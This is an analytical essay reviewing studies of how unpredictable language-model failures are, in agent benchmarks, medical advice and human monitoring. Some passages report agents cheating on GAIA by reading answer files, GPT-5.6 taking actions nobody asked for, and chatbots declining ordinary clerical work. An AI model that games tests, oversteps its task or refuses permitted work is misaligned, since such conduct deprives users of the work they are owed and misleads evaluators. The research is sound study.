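Razavi and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer a variation correctly when it was closer to the original question, and that the prediction methods also worked better on these closer variations. This may be because the models had seen the original questions in training, in which case similarity to the original won't help someone with a new question. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026) starts from the more hopeful hypothesis that failures follow patterns across related prompts. It cites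 earlier work in which perplexity and linguistic features helped to predict performance, so the negative findings of Leidinger and colleagues may not hold everywhere.

People might predict these failures better than software does. They know what a question means, and they may recognize a confusing phrase because it confuses them too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models had trouble with similar one-word changes to everyday reasoning problems, although some of those changes altered the right answer. But users have no obvious way to tell whether "Please" or "I order you" will work better on a particular physics question.

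A short search found no experiment that asks people to predict which of two rewordings will fail. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on users being unable to do it. Researchers could test this cheaply by taking questions like the 20 or more on which GPT-4o's accuracy shifted most with the opening, showing people both versions, and asking which one the model gets right more often. Guessing would score 50%. Participants should get feedback over many rounds, because a pattern that nobody guesses at first may still be easy to learn. If they stayed near 50%, careful phrasing would not protect users from these failures. If they reached 80%, the fourth step of the argument, that users' mental models stay inaccurate, would be wrong for this kind of error, and a short training course might be enough to address it.

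## Agents given the same task again or in other words

An agent has more opportunities than a chatbot to go wrong because it may search the web, open a file and run code before it answers. A small difference at the first step can change every later one. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much agents' results vary when a task is repeated exactly and when only its wording changes. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

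### Four dimensions of reliability

The group took its framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

*Consistency* means behaving the same way under the same conditions. The US aviation regulator requires this of flight-critical software. *Robustness* means continuing to work when conditions change, which is why aircraft makers test sensors in extreme temperatures and heavy vibration. *Predictability* means that failures happen where people expect them. Nuclear engineers list thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. Many safety systems switch to a limited "safe mode" when uncertainty is too high. *Safety* concerns how much harm a failure does. Aviation's target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

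Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody can list the conditions an agent will meet, and "failure" is ambiguous when an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. They offer 12 separate measures as a working substitute.

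The measure of predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results, so it doesn't test whether users can predict failures. A user might know from experience that an agent always gets hotel bookings wrong, even if the agent reports 95% confidence every time.

### The tests

The first set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

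Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. Agents also received five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote to look hastily typed, with abbreviations and small mistakes. In further runs, the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail or changed the format of the data, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

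Some agents had been able to cheat on GAIA. The folder with a task's files also held its answer, and agents often went straight to websites that publish the answers. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the Princeton group blocked both ways of cheating before the final version of the paper.

### Five attempts at the same task

*Outcome consistency* is (2p − 1)² averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. If it succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. If it approves the same refund in three runs and denies it in two, the score is 0.04.

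The paper's preprint had an error in this formula that gave a score of 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so outcome consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low.

An agent can have high outcome consistency and still get most questions wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, the weakest agent got 12.9% of the questions right and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got 79.2% right.

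GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of GAIA right, with an outcome consistency of only 0.60. Consistency is easier to interpret when converted to the share of pairs of runs on the same task that disagree. For example, if an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. With five runs per task, the overall share is ⅝ × (1 − consistency), which is 25% for GPT-5.5. So another attempt at a GAIA task will succeed about 80% of the time if GPT-5.5 has just solved it, and about 34% of the time if it has just failed.

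This variation limits how well anyone could foresee GPT-5.5's failures. Imagine a user who knows the exact chance of success on every task and always predicts the likelier result. If half of the tasks had even odds and the other half were certain, two runs would disagree 25% of the time, and this user would be wrong about 25% of attempts. If every task had odds of about 85 to 15 one way or the other, two runs would disagree just as often, but the user would be wrong about only 15%. Every other mixture with the same disagreement rate gives an error rate between these two, so even a user with a perfect mental model would mispredict at least 15% of GPT-5.5's attempts on this test. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same calculation gives an error rate between 5% and 10%. It fails on 21% of attempts, so most of its failures are foreseeable in principle.

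Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using the same mix of actions and 0.53 for keeping them in the same order, so someone supervising it would have trouble learning what a normal run looks like.

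### Paraphrases and broken tools

*Prompt robustness* is the agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solves 70 of 100 tasks as originally worded and 63 after paraphrasing scores 0.9.

This ratio can hide failures that users can't foresee. Suppose the agent solves 70 tasks in the original wording. After paraphrasing, it fails 8 of those but solves 8 that it had failed before. It still solves 70, so it scores 1, although 16 outcomes changed. If it instead solved 20 that it had failed before, the score would still be capped at 1, although 28 outcomes changed. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 has a prompt robustness of 1.000, but its outcome consistency of 0.829 implies that about 3 of the 26 results would change between two runs with no rewording. The reliable@10 measure avoids this problem by requiring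 success on every version of a request.

On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the best overall reliability score kept only 77% of its accuracy when questions were paraphrased, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. The one agent that scored 1.00 had solved just 34.4% of the original questions. Rabanser and colleagues think that paraphrases lower accuracy less on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently can run a different web search, and later steps then compound the misunderstanding.

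Some of these losses may come from the paraphrases themselves. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase of it names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A paraphrase could also drop a detail. The researchers' filter removed stray formatting and texts of under ten characters, but it didn't check whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning.

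Agents seemed to cope much better with technical faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all of them kept at least 91% when formats changed. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle real faults well but have trouble with phrasing.

I find the contrast less puzzling than that, because the fault test looks rather gentle. The researchers' software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls but, according to their published pseudocode, retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore reached the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that made ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about four tasks out of five, whereas a paraphrase affects every task. The researchers acknowledge that their faults and format changes cover only a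 small part of what agents meet in practice.

### Confidence after the task

Suppose an agent does four tasks and reports confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. It succeeds on three of them. Its average confidence is 75% and so is its success rate, so its confidence calibration is perfect if the four tasks count as one group. (Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and success.)

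They measure discrimination by AUC, which they call AUROC. Here, it is how often a success had higher confidence than a failure. If the agent failed on the task it was 60% sure of, all three successes rank above the failure and the AUROC is 1. If it failed on the 80% task instead, calibration is the same, but only one success ranks above the failure and the AUROC is 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

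Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. GPT-5.5's AUROC on τ-bench was 0.72, compared with 0.57 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Part of that gain could be chance, because there are only 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 fails about five per run. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash gets far more questions right than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence is much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57, down from 0.77.

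The group's combined measure of predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. This measure gives some credit for accuracy alone. An agent that is right 79.2% of the time and reports 79.2% confidence after every task scores 1 − 0.792 × 0.208 ≈ 0.84, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash had that accuracy on GAIA but scored 0.80, so its varying confidence ratings were a worse forecast than the same 79.2% for all 165 tasks would have been. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored below its constant-confidence baseline, with 0.78 against 0.82. GPT-5.5 beat its baseline on GAIA, with 0.80 against 0.77, but roughly matched it on τ-bench.

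### How much has improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score, with equal weight on each. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare but severe harm. Their main finding is that over 24 months, accuracy improved greatly but the overall score rose only slightly. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

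How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how one measures it. Princeton's *Provider: Google* shows a clear lag. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rises from 52.5% to 76.2%, which halves the errors, but overall reliability rises only from 0.78 to 0.82, which closes about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. On τ-bench, reliability nearly kept pace. GPT-5.5 made 48% fewer errors than GPT-5.2 and closed about 40% of the gap to perfect reliability, going from 0.81 to 0.89.

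The overall score also includes things that matter little to a user who wants a correct answer, such as whether the agent's running costs vary. Outcome consistency and prompt robustness, the two measures closest to the user's problem, each make up a ninth of the score. A user choosing an agent is better off checking those two directly.

Recent models were also safer, in that they broke fewer rules, such as the one requiring the agent to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-5.5 still broke at least one rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench attempts, according to GPT-4o, which can make mistakes when checking for violations.

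### Random and systematic errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' error is random and how much is systematic. The researchers, several from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues none.

They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

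Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the average squared error that comes from variance. The model's code for programming tasks was checked with unit tests, which are small programs that each test one behaviour. Suppose the code passes a test in 80% of runs. With a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.2. Bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so incoherence is 80%. If the code fails every time, incoherence is 0. For pass-or-fail results, incoherence is the share of failures that a fresh attempt would fix.

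The same share follows from Princeton's figures for accuracy and outcome consistency:

| Agent | Test | Accuracy | Failures that a fresh attempt would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 16% |
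| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 26% |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of these failures would happen again, so most are systematic rather than random. But the newer model had a higher share of random failures in all three pairs of older and newer models. One plausible reason is that developers can find and fix failures that happen every time, which leaves the intermittent ones. Three pairs are not many, though, and the differences are small for the two Pro models.

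Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern with model size, at least on hard questions. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, of up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

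Their clearest result is that a model's errors were more incoherent the more it reasoned or the more actions it took. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. Harder tasks take longer, which might explain the result, so they also compared runs on the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Errors were still considerably more random in the runs with more reasoning.

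Accuracy was about the same in both halves, so a user who sees an agent take twice as long as usual can't conclude that a mistake is more likely, only that its mistakes are less repeatable.

In the multiple-choice tests, each run also had different worked examples in the prompt, so the variance came partly from the input and partly from chance. All the tasks had clear right answers. The researchers believe none had badly specified goals, and they expect systematic error to dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong goal.

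Users may not be able to foresee an error that is "systematic" in this sense. A model that fails on every sum beginning with "Add" has zero incoherence on those sums, even if the errors baffle its users.

Random errors are easy to reduce when answers can be averaged. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of graduate-level science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging rarely works for agents that act on the world, because actions such as issuing a refund can't be repeated and averaged. An alternative is to run a task only twice, in a test environment, and have a person review any disagreement. With GPT-5.5 on GAIA, this would flag about a third of the failures and a fifth of the successes.

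### One exam, twelve chatbots, three runs

People using chatbots for office work can run into much cruder inconsistency than this. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 chatbots on a clerical job from a medical school. Each had to read a 60-question exam on hormones and list eight details of every question, such as its score, chapter and difficulty. The researchers used ordinary web accounts and ran the same prompt three times per model in May and June 2026. They counted a question as done only if all eight details were right.

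Five models averaged at least 93%, and the other seven averaged 67% or less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in any run. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were each perfect in two of three runs and failed the other completely, GLM-5.1 because it refused to read the Word file and Kimi because its platform cut it off partway. Gemini 3.5 Flash was perfect once and declined the job twice, on the grounds that it was only a language model.

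Zhang, Qu and colleagues write that a single run would have ranked such models among the best. That would have taken luck for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a two-in-three chance of refusing in any single run. Even with three runs, a model that fails a third of the time passes all three 30% of the time, so some of the models that passed may be less dependable than they look.

The study ranks models by how much usable work they deliver. A ranking by how easily users could anticipate or notice the failures would look different. Refusals are easy to notice. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, finished every run but got only 26% of the questions entirely right, mainly because it shortened the description of what each question tests. It did this in every run, so a user could learn to check that column. The failure users were most likely to miss affected a single question, where four models replaced the examiner's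 label for the required level of knowledge with one of their own, and the resulting row looked like any other in the table.

### Whether capability will make reliability redundant

Of two equally accurate models, one may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developer can find those tasks and keep the model from being used on them, while the other may fail on different tasks each time. This difference disappears if both models are always right, since they are then also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues discuss in an appendix the objection that developers should therefore just make models more accurate. They accept the objection for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous" below that. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

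The point about equal accuracy seems right, and the GAIA results support it. The point about harder tests is weaker. Researchers make tests harder in order to tell models apart, but an airline's refund requests don't get harder each year, so an agent can become good enough for one job while still failing half of the newest benchmark.

Accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be, because two runs can disagree only if one of them fails. At 90% accuracy they can disagree at most 18% of the time, and at 99% at most 2%. The objection therefore holds for a 99% accurate agent doing a job with modest stakes, much as Gans's walker no longer needs to see the pylons once there are enough of them.

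The problem persists because people give better agents longer jobs and less supervision. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 50-step job only about 61% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate unpredictable failures in 10% of them, but a company whose agent issues refunds without review can't tolerate that failure rate.

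More capable models don't always make fewer errors on a given job. In *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, the data company Toloka tested GPT-5.6 on 711 office workflows, such as updating records, and graded only the final state of the database. The larger version, Sol, scored about 4 points below GPT-5.5, even though it beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of agents. The smaller version, Terra, scored 7 to 9 points below GPT-5.5. The previous upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, had gained 3 points on the same workflows.

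Toloka examined the workflows that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed. In two-thirds of these failures, GPT-5.6 took an action nobody had asked for or wrote a wrong value. It almost always found the right information. These errors repeat from run to run, so users could eventually learn to expect them. But a user who kept checking only whether the agent had found the right record would miss nearly all of them.

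## Patients describing symptoms in their own words

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a headache needs an ambulance usually can't check the answer, and rephrasing the question may only leave them with two answers to choose between. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomized trial of how people manage in this position.

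A conversation about symptoms can end badly for three reasons. The user may leave out a fact the model needs, wording with no medical meaning may change the model's answer, or the user may get good advice and not follow it. Only the effect of irrelevant wording directly supports the argument that models' errors are unpredictable, because a missing fact would mislead a human doctor too, and patients also disregard doctors' advice.

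### Ten cases and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each case might involve. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK worked through up to two cases each, as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

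The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case, with no user involved. The table compares those results with how often a relevant condition came up in the models' conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right level of care, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
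| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but was better at naming conditions, getting them right more than 40% of the time according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

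### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of the tests with the full case and in 69% of the conversations, but participants named one in under 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop, of about 26 points, includes both cases where users left out facts and cases where models misread messages. The second drop, of at least 34 points, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so more than half of the total loss has little to do with how users worded their messages.

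The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct, so participants weren't simply ignoring good advice. Of the conditions in their final answers, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, but a change of wording didn't cause that.

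Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only 7 of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that one participant with gallstones told the model about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion.

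Doctors ask questions to fill in missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and a fully written case. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that asked good questions could recover many missing facts, but this wouldn't help much if extra spaces in the patient's reply could change its advice.

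The transcripts contain less evidence of models reacting to irrelevant wording. In two of the 30, the model focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In the second case, a doctor might also have asked about recent travel.

### Two descriptions of one haemorrhage

In the trial's best-known example, two people were given the same case, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and both used GPT-4o. One described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other described "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck and an aversion to light. GPT-4o recommended going to the emergency room.

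According to Science News, resting in a dark room might have killed the patient. Bean told the magazine that "very, very small words make very big differences".

The two messages differ slightly in meaning, because only the second user said that the headache came on suddenly, a warning sign that GPT-4o repeated in its reply. The example is therefore partly about missing information. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is worrying even without a sudden onset, and GPT-4o could have asked the first user how the headache began. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why the advice changed. Chance may also explain some of the change, and sending each message 100 times would show how much of the difference came from the words.

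Patients who don't know that sudden onset is important can't foresee that leaving out "suddenly" will change the advice. It hardly matters to them whether the word is a fact or a turn of phrase, but the distinction affects the remedy, since a model can prompt them for a missing fact.

Bean and colleagues argue that sensitivity to small changes makes it hard for users to form mental models of these systems. The trial didn't measure this, because nobody asked participants to predict when the model would be wrong.

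Developers may not foresee these failures either. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, 61% of the final answers named a relevant condition, and the results for each case were at best weakly related to those of real people. Ten simulated patients with the same case and model usually all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one, while real people's results varied much more.

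### Typing errors, extra spaces and tone

To isolate the effect of wording, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025) changed patient messages in nine ways that should make no medical difference. The messages came from Reddit posts and from cancer cases written by GPT-4, and the researchers removed cases where the patient's gender was medically relevant. They then had GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answer the messages.

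The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. They counted how often rewording the message changed this advice, then subtracted how often it changed when they repeated the original message. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for the advice to manage at home.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in the advice | Extra cases wrongly told to manage at home |
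|---|---|---|
| Colourful, more dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The rows about typing are the most convincing because simple text rules made those changes and could not have altered a symptom. The smaller Llama 3 model made the changes of tone and gender, and it might have changed a fact. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a physician checked 60 patient-style rewrites by a language model and found that eight had altered the urgency or the content. In *The Medium is the Message*, Llama 3 also extracted the advice from the replies, although the researchers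 checked its work by hand.

Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, even though more patients wrongly got advice to stay at home, so other errors must have become less common. Similarly, the politeness of a prompt changed GPT-4o's results on individual questions but not its average. But in a separate test, where models had to name the disease in 1,333 exam-style cases, each of the seven changes tested lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points.

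With most of the changes, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician shifted more often for women than for men, and it more often wrongly told women not to go. Extra spaces in the message led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The researchers also removed every sign of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the remaining text, a guess that patients have no way to see. They found similar gaps between the patients the model took for women and those it took for men.

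Gourabathina and colleagues add that they don't expect any particular change to shift advice reliably in one direction. If they're right, a patient can't protect herself with a simple rule such as avoiding capital letters.

### Doctors given the same rewritten messages

Dramatic language might reasonably affect a doctor's advice too. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sense and Sensitivity* by giving ten physicians and five models messages with altered gender or tone. No physician saw two versions of the same case. Schneier and Sanders's essay lacked such a comparison, and this study supplies the half that concerns rewording.

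On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority advice 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). With colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points, far more than the physicians' did.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average after the rewrites, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 lost about 3.5 points, Qwen2.5 lost 13 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 14. Choosing the cases this way guarantees that the physicians look stable, so their 0.8 isn't a fair estimate of how steady doctors are. The models' losses are still informative because they occurred on cases where the rewording didn't change most doctors' advice.

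MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate on the original messages. A patient choosing between it and GPT-4o would have to weigh MedGemma's smaller drop against GPT-4o's higher accuracy on those messages.

The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* mostly leaned towards recommending unnecessary care, and the rewrites often made this worse. In the earlier study, rewording led to more wrong advice to stay at home. The two studies used different models and measures, but a patient who had learned to doubt one model's advice to stay at home might need to doubt the next model's advice to seek care.

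### Accounts of distress

In replies to mental health questions, omissions can matter more than errors. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) built 2,075 questions from four elements: who is asking, the topic, the person's circumstances, and the tone. Llama 3.3 answered them, and three people checked every reply. They found hallucinations (false clinical statements or invented resources) in 6.5% of replies and omissions of important guidance in 13.2%. The omission rate was 36.2% for questions about crisis and suicidal thoughts.

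The paper's abstract attributes failures mainly to context and tone, but the evidence for context is stronger. When the researchers matched questions on the other three elements, those that led to omissions had longer accounts of the person's circumstances (about 22 words, compared with 13), harder sentences and more unclear pronouns. When they matched questions on everything except tone, the tone labels didn't differ significantly between failures and successes. Tone still helped a statistical model predict omissions, with "hopeless" and "anxious" among the stronger signals, but questions with a distressed tone may also differ in other ways.

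This is only indirect evidence about irrelevant wording, because the circumstances differed in content as well as style, and a question with an unclear pronoun may be missing a fact. People can also learn to expect the high rate of omissions in crises, since it depends on the topic. But a person in crisis would find it hard to notice that a sympathetic reply has left out a helpline.

### Results on newer models

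Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are much better at health questions than the GPT-4o version in the trial, and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should help most when patients leave out facts.

Newer results show a milder effect of wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked both whether a treatment works and whether it doesn't. Answers to the two questions reached the same conclusion about the evidence 72.0% of the time. But answers agreed only 76.2% of the time even when the positive question was repeated word for word, so most of the disagreement came from chance.

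In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 low-risk health questions in more and less medically literate language. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Every model gave less complete answers to the less literate wordings, but in English the difference was only 0.08 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Patients are unlikely to notice this difference, because they can't see the answers that another wording would have produced.

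Emergencies are harder to judge. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of the responses to clear emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. That figure comes from four cases, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of each case on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they could answer freely. All the answers in that 50% advised same-day care, which counts as too slow on the scale.

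Across all 60 cases in the original test, rewriting the prompts as patients' messages and allowing free-form answers lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%. With the same messages but a one-letter answer, accuracy was 84.4%. The patient-style wording evidently did little to lower accuracy on average, and the answer format mattered more.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 8% of its responses to high-risk breathing problems, and Grok 4.1 did so in 22%.

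The clearest recent case of an unforeseeable reaction involves a safety feature in ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner with a crisis helpline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the message. When they added normal laboratory results, which don't make such thoughts less dangerous, it appeared in none. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Ramaswamy and colleagues connect this to trust calibration, since users have "no basis to anticipate when it will or will not fire".

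## Monitoring for failures that cannot be anticipated: the engine-gauge experiments

Someone who can't predict which outputs will be wrong might still catch the errors by staying watchful. Psychologists have tested this with simulated cockpits. Their best-known result comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which found that people caught more of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. This seems to count against the idea that unpredictable failures make people worse at monitoring.

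### Two missed faults in ten minutes, or seven

The 1993 paper covers two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be one of them, with 24 people. On one screen, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four engine gauges.

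Each ten-minute block contained sixteen faults, in which a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, a red light came on, and the gauge was back to normal within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The gauge then reset itself, so a participant who missed the fault might never find out.

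| Group | Faults the software caught per block | Faults left for the person | Share of those the person caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | low throughout |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | low throughout |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks | over 80% after the fourth block |

Half of the constant-reliability participants used automation at the high reliability level and half at the low level, so average reliability was about 72% in both the constant and variable conditions. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and they had to supervise it.

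The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group caught significantly more failures in all eleven later blocks. It did just as well on the other two jobs, so it wasn't neglecting them to watch the gauges. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant groups improved but did not catch up.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the constant-reliability groups' poor detection complacency. They suggest that people using an unchanging system form an early view of it and stop questioning it, while people using a changing system keep reassessing it. The effect depended on people having other tasks to do. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, according to the 1993 paper, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

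### Which part was unpredictable

If monitoring simply got worse as a system became less predictable, the variable group should have done worst. But "constant" here refers only to the error rate. In every group, the faults came at irregular intervals and were spread equally over the four gauges, and nothing in the published design would have helped a participant guess which faults the software would miss. The experiment therefore compares a steady rate of unforeseeable failures with a changing one. It has no group whose software failed in a way people could learn, for example only on the pressure gauges. If the argument about predictability is right, such a group should do best.

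The variable group's advantage fits a narrower version of the argument. A participant who has just dealt with seven missed faults in ten minutes has good reason to watch the gauges. The experience makes her more alert in general, but she still doesn't know which gauge to check or when. Anticipatory monitoring requires a cue that a failure is more likely now or in a particular place.

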